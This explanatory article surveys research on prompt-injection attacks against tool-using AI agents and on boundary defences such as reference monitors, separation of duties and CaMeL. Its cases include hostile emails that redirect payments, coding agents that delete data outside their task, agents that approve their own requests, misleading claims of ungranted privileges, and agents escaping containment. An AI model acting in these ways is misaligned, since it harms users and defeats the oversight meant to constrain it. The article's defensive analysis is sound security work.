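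The researchers designed six tools, for managing files, querying a database, running code, sending messages, looking up users and checking the weather. The model received a documented schema for each tool, but the server also silently accepted hidden parameters from a fuller schema. Every tool except the weather one had some risky hidden parameters, such as one that deletes files or one that turns off the sandbox (the confined environment in which code runs). The researchers phrased each task in four ways and used two system prompts, one of which forbade undocumented parameters. They tested 16 models, half open and half commercial, for a total of 768 cases.

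Models submitted a risky undocumented parameter in 0.78% of cases, or six calls. All six came from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The stricter system prompt lowered the rate from 0.93% to 0.60%, but that difference is only about one call and means little. The measure may also understate how often models overreach, because it counts only calls that use the exact name of a hidden parameter. Alam and colleagues put wrong guesses in a separate category. Schemas can solve this problem if the harness or the server rejects every argument the schema doesn't list.

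By the second measure, 65.95% of responses contained text that claimed or implied a privilege nobody had granted, such as running code outside the sandbox. The rate was slightly higher with the stricter system prompt, at 67.3% compared with 64.6%. Alam and colleagues call the contrast between the two measures a "safety illusion", in which models look compliant but express unsafe intent.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because the tasks asked for privileged behaviour. One was to run code outside the sandbox, and another was to send a copy of a chat without the other person knowing. The more permissive system prompt also instructed models to "try your best" with the tool even if the task needed an undocumented capability. A model that accepts such a request and repeats its wording can easily be counted as claiming the privilege. Rates ranged from 0% for the weather tool to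 100% for running code, but only from 58.3% to 75.0% between models, which suggests that the score depended more on the request than on the model.

The measure also scores what a model writes about a call, using a keyword filter and then a second language model. No tool ran in the experiment. In one published example, the model claimed that its code would run outside the sandbox, but the call contained only the code, so a real server would have run it inside the sandbox. A user might still believe the false claim, or the model might rely on it in a later step. But 65.95% is a rate of misleading descriptions under pressure, and is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their permissions.

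### Doing more than the user asked

The cancelled rent needs another explanation, because the tool, the standing order and the permission all exist. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of behaviour on harmless tasks. In one, the user asks for a casual tidy-up of a five-file folder. Two files are obviously rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four coding agents in their illustration deleted the backup.

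Users rarely list what an agent must leave alone, so it has to infer the limits of the task from context. Qu and colleagues tested how much this matters using 76 scenarios, each written with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, an open model run in the Claude Code harness, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. These scenarios were probably unusually sensitive to the wording. In a larger set that also varied other features of the tasks, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

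The harness made a larger difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, compared with 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The automatic scoring somewhat overstates these rates. When people checked 50 runs, they confirmed only 76% of the violations it had reported, and all the false alarms came from one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, though its scenarios were built to elicit them. None of these figures is an estimate for everyday use, but out-of-scope actions do occur there. Qu and colleagues cite two incidents in which coding agents destroyed production data.

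Grading may also contribute. Qu and colleagues point out that the usual coding benchmarks check whether the agent solved the task, so a run that also destroys the passwords can still get full marks. A developer who selects models on those scores cannot tell which agents avoid such damage.

### Invented software packages

Attackers can exploit some hallucinations. Programmers build software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone can upload a package under an unused name, and installing it can run whatever code it contains. If models keep recommending a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can create one with that name and wait for people to install it. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the attack in 2023, and it was named "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting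 meets dependency confusion* (2025).

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% didn't exist, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Rates were about 10% higher for recent topics, as one would expect if models know less about packages that became popular after their training.

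How often an invented name recurs matters more to an attacker than the total number of invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Three of the four models they examined closely also distinguished real package names from invented ones more than 75% of the time, including names the models had invented themselves. Those models therefore had some information about which names were false but still generated them, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing.

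Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of their package mentions, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, while Churilov counted only install commands and import statements. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so in principle one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be exploiting this so far. Within about six months, real packages existed under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

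Churilov tested models that wrote code from memory, but agents can look things up. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026), giving eight models retrieved information lowered the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of these models were very small, so leading models might invent fewer packages both with and without retrieval. Checking that a package exists before installing it would catch the remaining invented names, but Spracklen and colleagues warn that a name passes this check once an attacker registers it.

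### Mistakes and attacks at the boundary

A wrong account number may come from a stranger's email, or the model may have made it up. The harness receives the same kind of text in both cases, so one rule, such as checking the number against the supplier records, can block both payments.

An attacker who discovers the rule can look for a payment that it allows, but a model that invents account numbers isn't trying to get around it. If the rule catches 99% of invented numbers this month, it will probably catch about 99% next month, as long as the model, the tools and the tasks stay much the same. This sort of forecast can fail badly when attackers adapt, as the tests of twelve defences against injection showed. Another difference is that an invented account number may belong to nobody, in which case the payment would probably fail, whereas a thief supplies a number that works.

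The contrast is less sharp when the model retries after a refusal. An assistant that keeps trying to pay Alder may, after enough attempts, make a harmful call that the rule allows, even though it isn't trying to defeat the rule.

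## What is the case for checking commands at execution?

Checking payments against the supplier records works whatever caused the wrong account number, and several researchers have built a general argument on this property of checks at the boundary. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can do harm only through an action, such as a payment or a deletion.
2. Every action has to cross the execution boundary.
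3. A check at the boundary can refuse an action without establishing why the model proposed it.
4. The check can be ordinary code that people can read and test.
5. Safety therefore need not rest on the model.

The first premise is partly true, because a model's text changes no file or bank account by itself. But people act on text too. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists a New York lawyer who filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and Air Canada, which was held responsible for a refund policy that its assistant had invented. A check on tool calls would not have caught either error. Fokou (2026) accepts this limit in *PARALLAX*, which excludes harmful text and text that persuades a user to do something harmful. The premise is best read as a statement of which harms the argument covers.

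Ng and colleagues propose extending the checks to some of the other harms. The harness would mark a task as finished only once it has evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own report, such as a passing test or a citation the harness has looked up. For the bookkeeper, this could be the bank's record of the payment to Alder. Only two of the 12 public agent systems they examined documented such a requirement.

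Every action must cross the boundary, a design requirement that security engineers call complete mediation and that developers can fail to meet. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that if a reference monitor mediates all of an agent's effects, the agent stays within the monitor's rules however its model behaves. The proof assumes that the monitor can observe every effect, so it does not hold if any tool bypasses the monitor. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can also run scripts and read a file containing the bank password. A script could then make a payment without the payment tool, so checking only that tool would not be enough.

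### The reference monitor

The other two premises are older. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that assumed any user might be hostile. The panel recommended a reference monitor rather than an inspection of everyone's programs. The monitor would check each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of its user's permissions.

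Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time failed the last two requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify.

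The panel also put little trust in hiring teams to attack a system. Every known team had succeeded, but even if a team had failed, the system might still have been insecure. Similarly, a model that resists every attack in a test may still be insecure, as the adaptive attacks on twelve published defences showed.

The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* applies the three requirements to a language model, which fails them all. Text in the input can change its behaviour, it doesn't work reliably as a gate, and nobody can verify billions of parameters. These failures are a good reason not to use a model as the reference monitor, but training models to resist injections is still worthwhile because it can make bad proposals rarer.

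Whether ordinary code can do the check depends on the rule. An article published by O'Reilly gives the example of a purchasing agent that may approve invoices of up to $50,000. A few lines of code can refuse an approval for $1.2 million, whatever led the model to propose it, but only because the amount arrives in a labelled field. If the agent sent the sentence "please approve the Acme invoice", something would have to interpret it, probably another language model. Other rules, such as "share nothing sensitive", have no labelled field to check. What counts as sensitive depends on the context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages can't express this rule. The fourth premise is therefore true of some rules, and people dispute how much those rules can cover.

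### The confused deputy

A reference monitor needs the user behind each request to be correctly identified. Anderson assumed that other security measures would do this. An agent makes this harder because all its tool calls arrive under the bookkeeper's name, including any caused by a stranger's email.

A similar problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, got its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked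 whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the records.

Tymshare lost its billing information even though the check ran and gave the correct answer. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. This is a difficulty for the third premise. Even if a check can ignore why a model proposed an action, it sometimes has to consider whose authority the model is using.

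Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there. Similarly, the bookkeeper's request could come with permission to pay only Alder.

David C reports a simpler rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The assistant would then lose the payment tool as soon as it opened the stranger's email. But it would also lose the tool when it opened Alder's invoice, since Alder has no right to make payments from the firm's account. A usable design would have to let the invoice supply the amount without giving Alder any other control over the payment.

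### Three papers from 2026

The first of three papers that apply these ideas to agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, appeared in February. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, claim that training alone can't guarantee that a model will keep commands and data apart. They also claim that a guarantee against forbidden actions needs deterministic enforcement outside the model, meaning a mechanism that always gives the same decision for the same inputs, and that such enforcement is enough to stop forbidden actions by the tools it covers.

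Their theorem for the first claim states only that some attacker's text will make the model treat that text as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". Language models give some probability to almost any output, so this would be true whether a model failed once in ten attempts or once in a billion, and the theorem doesn't help anyone judge how good a trained model is. The argument also relies partly on attackers imitating role tags, which a well-written library prevents. The claim that training offers no guarantee still stands, because genuine tags don't bind the model either.

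The third claim is close to true by definition. If a gate works correctly and every action goes through it, the actions it denies don't happen. The theorem is useful mainly because it lists the conditions for this guarantee, which don't include the model behaving correctly. Bhattarai and Vu claim a guarantee only for authorisation security, which means preventing actions that nobody has permitted, and not for overall safety, which also covers harm from permitted actions.

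In April, Fokou proposed dividing the agent into two processes. One runs the model and has no access to files, the network or the command line. The other can carry out actions but contains no model that reasons about the task. An independent checker stands between them. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has a similar structure. Its code that handles network traffic, where a break-in is most likely, runs in a process with few privileges.

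Fokou also tested the checker without the model, sending 280 harmful tool calls straight to it as though an attacker already had full control of the agent. The checker blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate calls. A stricter setting blocked all 280 but also 18 of the legitimate calls. These results probably overstate how well the checker works, because Fokou had added rules after earlier testing exposed gaps. New attacks might well expose more gaps.

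*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* followed in May. It analyzes eleven attacks on real agents and argues more broadly for explicit policies. With such policies, people can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it, and can check the rules and the enforcement code against a specification. They can also tighten a policy without undoing earlier protection. If the firm withdraws the assistant's permission to cancel standing orders, everything the firm had already forbidden stays forbidden, as long as the enforcement still works. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because a model that has learned to resist one attack may become more vulnerable to another.

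### What training, checks and permissions each change

A simple formula shows how the different safeguards fit together. It is only an illustration, and the figures that follow are invented.

```
expected harm = P(bad proposal)
              × P(allowed, given a bad proposal)
              × average damage if allowed
```

Training lowers the first factor, a check at the boundary lowers the second, and narrower permissions mostly lower the third. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, each of which tries to redirect a payment:

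| Safeguard | Bad proposals | Share allowed | Average damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100% | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| Better training | 0.1% | 100% | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Check against supplier records | 1% | 5% | £5,000 | £2,500 |
| £2,000 limit on payments | 1% | 100% | £2,000 | £20,000 |
| All three | 0.1% | 5% | £2,000 | £100 |

The row for the limit assumes that attackers respond by asking for £2,000 and that each gets only one payment, so a real limit would have to cover the total as well as each payment.

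The last row is probably too optimistic, because it treats the safeguards as independent. Without better training, the model proposes ten bad payments a year, and an average of one every two years gets past the check. Better training prevents nine of the ten. If those nine were all crude attempts that the check would have blocked, one bad payment still gets through every two years on average, and the expected loss is £1,000 instead of £100.

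A check written in code can bring the second factor to exactly zero for some actions. If the assistant has no permission to cancel standing orders, and the monitor works and covers every route, the assistant can't cancel the rent payment, however often the model proposes it. Training can make the first factor very small, but nobody knows how to show that it is zero.

When the policy allows an action, how often attacks succeed still depends heavily on the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested two small open models behind a monitor that determined which attacks could succeed. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 156 attempts against Qwen2.5-1.5B and in 12 of 156 against the larger Qwen2.5-7B. All 14 successes came from a single task, in which the attacker wanted false content in an action that the policy permitted.

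### Could better models make the check unnecessary?

Fokou left the model out of the test because preliminary runs couldn't show whether the checker made a difference. In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused to propose any of the harmful calls, with or without the checker. These attacks were evidently weaker than the adaptive ones that have defeated other trained models. Still, someone who runs a low-risk agent on a good model might reasonably wonder what a monitor would add.

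*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts parts of this objection: defences inside the model can prevent many attacks, and outside controls take engineering work, slow agents down and leave some tasks unfinished. It gives two replies. The first is that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what its user has authorised. This is true, but whoever writes the explicit policy has to interpret the same wishes, which the paper calls an open problem. The second, stronger reply is that a model's behaviour can vary from run to run, and even a model that always answers the same input the same way can fail when an attacker changes the input. A monitor checks each action against the policy however the model behaves.

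Bhattarai and Vu argue that even a perfectly aligned model would follow injected instructions because it can't verify where text came from, but this doesn't follow. A clerk who can't prove that an email is fraudulent can still decline to send the money it asks for, and training has taught models to do much the same. Their more convincing point is that a 5% attack success rate is not reassuring when one success can leak a password. A robust model may well be enough for a low-risk agent, but an assistant that makes payments also needs its commands checked at execution, not least because it can go wrong without an attacker.

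### A second model as the judge

Where code can't express a rule, a developer might have a second model review each proposed action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that nobody can state precisely what such a judge will allow, and that attackers can target it as they target the first model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that even a judge that runs as a separate program receives text the agent controls, so an attacker who can influence the agent's tool calls may be able to influence the judge through them.

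Fokou still uses a model as a judge, but not for every action. Fixed rules check an action first, then a pattern matcher alongside a trained classifier, then a language model, and finally a person. The language model receives the proposed action but not the conversation that led to it, which gives an attacker less opportunity to mislead it. Of the 280 blocked attacks in Fokou's breakdown, the fixed rules stopped 15%, the pattern matcher and classifier 58%, and the language model 26%.

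Fokou counts the first two stages as deterministic. A fixed classifier may give the same answer every time, but nobody can read the rule it applies, and readable rules were much of the reason for preferring ordinary code. The learned parts also made most of the mistakes. The language model misjudged all three attacks that got through on the default setting, and the classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms on the strict setting.

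The usual alternative in such cases is human approval. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends it for questions about content when the action depends on untrusted data, with a limit on how many requests the reviewer receives. Without a limit, an attacker could send so many that the reviewer starts approving them without reading. A model judge doesn't get tired, and it can reduce the share of bad proposals that get through, but developers have to remeasure its error rate whenever the model or the attacks change.

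### Agents that break out

A monitor is useful only if the agent can't bypass it, and more capable agents may be better at bypassing it. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents escaped their containment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the containment fell short of complete mediation and least privilege, so the incident doesn't show that containment is bound to fail.

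That is fair, but the same reply applies to almost any escape, because an escape usually means some route went unchecked or some permission was too broad. It matters more whether people can build containment that meets the principles. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small helps, since a small monitor has fewer flaws and people can verify more of it. But the monitor runs on a much larger operating system and network.

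A more capable agent may get a larger share of its bad proposals past the check, even if the check hasn't changed. It may also propose fewer bad actions if its training has gone well. A model that isn't looking for gaps in its containment is less likely to find one, so even people who mostly trust the monitor have a reason to keep working on alignment.

### The wrong layer, or one layer of several?

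The argument has a strong form, in which alignment is the wrong layer for making agents safe, and a weak form, in which alignment shouldn't be the only layer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defends the weak form. So does David C, who wants designers to focus on safeguards that don't use a model but also recommends marking untrusted text to make injection harder. The O'Reilly article advises developers to add checks to an agent's most dangerous actions first, then keep strengthening the model's defences against hostile input.

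The strong form is rarer than some of the titles suggest. The Next Web calls alignment "the wrong layer" only for questions such as who used a model, on what data and under whose policy, and it describes alignment as necessary. Fokou comes closer, arguing that no language-level mechanism, including training, can make agents safe, but still presents the design as an addition to safety training and leaves harmful text to that training. Bhattarai and Vu hold the strong form for authorisation and the weak form for safety as a whole.

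Ng and colleagues seem undecided about whether the model is also a unit of safety. In their abstract, they say the right unit is a checkable record of what the agent did, "not the model", but in their introduction they say "not only the model". They surveyed 52 incidents involving agents and other language-model systems, and assert that training was irrelevant or counterproductive in every case they describe. But they classified the incidents by which part of the harness could have prevented or reduced the harm. This can show that a better harness would have helped without ruling out that better training would have helped too.

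The strong form is right about actions that a rule can forbid outright, but wrong about actions that the assistant must be free to take. If the bookkeeper's assistant can't cancel standing orders, the firm doesn't have to trust the model not to cancel the rent payment. But Bhattarai and Vu note that someone with permission to send email can still send something harmful, and their design doesn't prevent it. The assistant has to be able to email Alder about an invoice, and a rule about who may receive its emails won't stop it from telling Alder something false.

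## How do designs that separate permissions from the model work?

To pay Alder, the assistant has to search a mailbox that anyone can write to and use a tool that moves money. Published designs let it do both without relying on the model to ignore a stranger's instructions. From least to most restrictive, they range from removing some tools to tracking every piece of data through the task and limiting where it can go.

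### Taking tools away

The harness can omit a tool's description from the context window. The model can still generate the tool's name, so the harness also has to refuse any call to it. A sandbox similarly restricts programs that the agent runs, by blocking access to files and network addresses.

Neither measure helps prevent misuse of a tool that the task needs. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected command can still put confidential data into a plausible email. The bookkeeper's assistant has to keep its payment tool, which is the one an attacker wants.

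The harness can instead withdraw tools partway through a task, before the model reads anything an attacker might have written. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) worked out when this is enough. He compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions in what it reads. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't also leak to some attacker. An agent meets this standard if the monitor permanently withdraws, at or before the first untrusted read, every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that secrets and refusals by the monitor don't affect when the model obeys an injection. Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the result from leaks to unwanted actions such as payments.

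Removing an agent's email tool too late gives little protection. Suppose the agent opens a stranger's message, looks up a private account number and only then loses the tool. The model may obey the message and send the number out before the tool is removed. Removing the tool just before the lookup could still allow a leak, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. The harness also can't safely return the tool later in the same session, while the stranger's message is still in the context window.

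Withdrawing the payment tool in time also stops the legitimate payment, as with the rule David C reports. Dongol's standard doesn't count that loss, because the imaginary agent loses the tool too, and an agent that can do nothing passes easily. Changing the order of the steps sometimes helps. The bookkeeper's request gives the amount and the supplier records hold the account number, so the assistant could pay Alder before opening the mailbox, but then it couldn't check that the invoice exists before paying.

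### Checking each call against the request

To let the assistant read the invoice first, a monitor has to check individual calls. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that material an agent reads during a task may supply facts but may not add operations, recipients or permissions that the user didn't grant. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's name. An instruction in the same result to send a copy to someone else would add a recipient, so the monitor should block that email.

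The paper's system, SARA, sits between the agent and its tools. Before the task starts, it turns the user's request into a contract, which lists the permitted operations, the people or objects they may affect, and any values the user gave. For the Alder task, the contract would permit a payment of £1,840 to Alder Ltd. The contract doesn't list the steps, because nobody knows yet which searches will find the invoice.

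Each time a tool returns a result, SARA passes it to a model that sees the available tools but not the user's request. This model judges whether the text would prompt a tool call by itself. If so, SARA records the tool and the values involved. For example, SARA records an email address in a request to forward a report, but not the same address in a signature. A record doesn't mean the text is malicious, since a legitimate invoice can also prompt a payment.

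Once SARA has found such text, it fully reviews every later call that has real side effects. A call has to pass three tests:

- Its operation and target must fall within the contract.
- The objects it depends on must come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
- Every argument must have an acceptable source, which can be the user's request, one of those earlier results, or a default that doesn't widen the task.

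If a value first appears in a recorded instruction, finding it again later doesn't give it an acceptable source. Otherwise, an attacker could ask for a payment to an account in one email, repeat the account number in a harmless-looking document, and wait for the agent to find it there. Taken literally, this restriction could also block an honest payment. If Alder's invoice asks for payment to account 20418857 and the assistant finds the same number in the supplier records only afterwards, the match doesn't count. Looking up the records before opening the invoice might avoid this.

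*APEX* (2026) describes another system that fixes a contract before the agent reads untrusted data. Its contract also states how the agent must determine each argument of a permitted action, for example by choosing the cheapest item from a particular list. When the agent proposes the action, scripts use records of what earlier calls returned to work out which values the contract allows. The records serve as evidence of facts, but the returned text has no authority. A model chooses only when the contract allows more than one value.

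APEX also replaces pieces of untrusted text that the task doesn't need with unpredictable markers. If a marker appears in a proposed call, the agent must have used text it didn't need, so APEX blocks the call. This catches some permitted actions that an attacker's text has influenced. APEX doesn't cover harm that the user's own authorisation allows, such as when the user asks for a reply based on an email thread that the attacker wrote.

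A contract also has to limit how often an agent may take an action. A list of approved payees blocks payments to anyone else, but Dongol notes that it doesn't stop an injection from causing a second payment to someone on the list.

### Splitting proposal from approval

Accountants have long separated duties so that whoever requests a payment can't also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this to agents that run commands. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor carries out the approved ones, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. The whole implementation is 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, small enough to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the mechanism completely. The agent can submit an action as a structured form, with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths. The gate then doesn't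 have to interpret shell commands, which an attacker can write in many equivalent ways.

An approval has to cover exactly what will run. Jing's first version checked only a description of the action, so an agent could submit a harmless file, change its contents after approval and run the new version. Another version accepted the same approval twice. In the final design, the gate records a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the file and refuses if the two differ. Each approval works only once. *L3M* (2026) presents a harness for agents that extend themselves. Its design is similar in that no party both writes a program and runs it. An agent can grant permissions to agents it has created but never to itself.

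Human approval needs the same precision. Dongol considers an agent that must ask its user before sending an email. If the user approves the next email whatever it contains, an injected command can use up that approval on a message full of private data, and the user's own reply then fails. If the user approves one exact text, the monitor blocks the injected message. The bookkeeper should therefore approve "£1,840 to Alder Ltd, account 20418857" rather than "the next payment".

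All this depends on an approver that the proposer can't control. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other, which people can't do. A second model acting as approver has the weaknesses of any model judge, and even a human approver needs accurate facts to check a payment against.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

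In the designs described so far, the model can still choose its next step after reading the latest result. A stricter design generates all the steps beforehand, using only the user's request. *ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, does this in three phases.

In the abstract phase, a model receives the request, and sometimes trusted notes about the system, but not the list of installed apps. It invents tools for the task, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types. It then uses a restricted form of Python to write a plan that calls these tools. For Alder, it might invent an invoice finder and a payment sender.

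Hiding the installed apps from the planner matters because their descriptions can contain attacks. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants to compare taxi fares from two apps, and one app's description includes an instruction to leave out the other. The attack worked on an earlier system that showed app descriptions to its planner. In ACE's concrete phase, a model matches the invented tools to installed apps one pair at a time, so one app's description can't affect how the model judges a rival app.

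Ordinary code then checks the complete plan before anything runs. Each app is cleared for certain kinds of information, and the code tracks the data from step to step. If a plan passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal information, ACE rejects it. In the execution phase, each app runs in its own container, and ACE treats its output only as data of the declared type. If a taxi app returns a paragraph of instructions where the plan expects a number, the result is a type error.

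The plan can contain branches and loops, but these cover only situations that the planner foresees. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to do whatever Alder's latest email requests, nobody can write the steps without reading the email.

A fixed plan can also take untrusted data as arguments. Dongol gives the example of an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The invoice may be ordinary, or it may also tell the agent to change the payee to Mallory, to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, or to delete the email afterwards. An agent that keeps to a plan with one payment and no deletion can't make the extra payment or delete the email, but it may still pay Mallory instead of Bob. This meets Dongol's definition of integrity, because an agent that never obeyed instructions in invoices would make the same payment if the invoice named Mallory as the payee. Preventing it requires checking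 where the payee's name came from.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, sets the plan in advance and also tracks the data that flows through it. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The planner, or privileged model, receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The reader, or quarantined model, processes that text and has no tools.

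*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains how the planner can use text that is never included in its input. If a task requires an email address from a message, the planner calls the reader to extract it, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as $VAR. The planner can put $VAR into a later tool call, and the software fills in the address when the call runs.

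In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole task as a program in restricted Python. For the Alder payment it might look like this invented example:

```
supplier = get_supplier("Alder Ltd")
messages = search_email("Alder Ltd March invoice")
invoice  = ask_reader("Find Alder's March invoice. Extract its number and total.",
                      messages, Invoice)
if invoice.total == 1840.00:
    make_payment(payee="Alder Ltd", account=supplier.account,
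                 amount=1840.00, reference=invoice.number)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags on the invoice number show that it came from the mailbox through the reader, while those on the account number show that it came from the supplier records. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that someone has written for that tool. The function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

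The fixed program and the tags protect against different attacks. The planner finishes the program before anyone opens the mailbox, so no email can add a line to it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that untrusted data can still affect which of the existing branches runs. A hostile email could get the reader to report the wrong total, leaving Alder unpaid, but it couldn't cause a second payment. The tags deal with attacks on the data. If the planner had taken the account number from the invoice, a hostile email could have changed it, and the payment policy would have had to use the tags to catch the change. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a program replies to the sender of an email. An injection can't alter the reply's subject or body, but the recipient's address comes from the email and stays marked as untrusted.

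Tags also protect secrets. Dongol shows that in a two-model agent without tags, an injection may get the reader model to quote the user's private notes in an answer that the program was going to send anyway.

The planner can reduce the reader's influence by having it extract facts and leaving decisions to code. In another of Dongol's examples, a support desk has the reader check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and releases the order details if the answer is yes. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can get the details by making the reader answer yes. In the repaired version, the reader extracts whatever credential the email contains, and code compares it with the real one. Likewise, the program for Alder has the reader extract the total and then compares it with £1,840, instead of having the reader judge whether the invoice is correct.

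CaMeL needs a lot of preparation. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool description. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policy functions, which Tallam and Miller expect to become unwieldy in organisations with hundreds of tools. They also note that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so an attacker who persuades the bookkeeper to paste in a malicious request can influence the planner's program.

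The same trust creates a vulnerability when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a coordinating agent that pastes a summary of database records into its instructions for a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treats those instructions as a user's request, including any command that an attacker hid in the database. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

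Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. They convert the program into a simplified model of its possible runs and test that model against rules about the whole sequence of calls, such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". CaMeL's own policies cover one call at a time, so a missing approval might be discovered only at the end of a long task. Another rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids transferring money if the recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. The Alder program passes because the bookkeeper stated the amount. It would have failed if the request had been to pay whatever amount was on the invoice.

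### The Alder payment under a monitor and under CaMeL

Suppose a monitor checks every call with side effects against a contract that permits one payment of £1,840 to Alder Ltd, to the account in the supplier records. The table compares this monitor with CaMeL running the program above or, when the planner makes the mistake, a faulty version of that program.

| Bad outcome | Monitor with this contract | CaMeL |
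|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email redirects the payment | Stopped at the boundary, because the account isn't Alder's | Stopped earlier, because the email can't change the program or the account it uses |
| The model calls "approve_invoice" | Stopped, because the tool doesn't exist | Stopped, because the interpreter has no such function |
| The model invents an account number | Stopped, because the number doesn't match the records | Let through if the planner writes the number into the program, unless the policy requires a number from the records |
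| The model cancels the rent | Stopped, because the contract permits no cancellation | Let through if the planner writes it into the program, unless a policy forbids it |
| A forged invoice gives false bank details | Stopped if the model uses them, unless the records are false too | Harmless, because the program uses the records, unless they are false too |

CaMeL's weaknesses in this table come from its trust in the planner. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version of the tags, any value the planner writes directly into the program is tagged as trusted, because no attacker could have supplied it. This includes an account number the planner has invented. A policy that rejects untrusted account numbers would accept the invented one, but a policy that accepts only numbers from the supplier records would block it. Similarly, no email can cause the rent cancellation, but nothing in CaMeL's basic design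 prevents the planner from including it by mistake.

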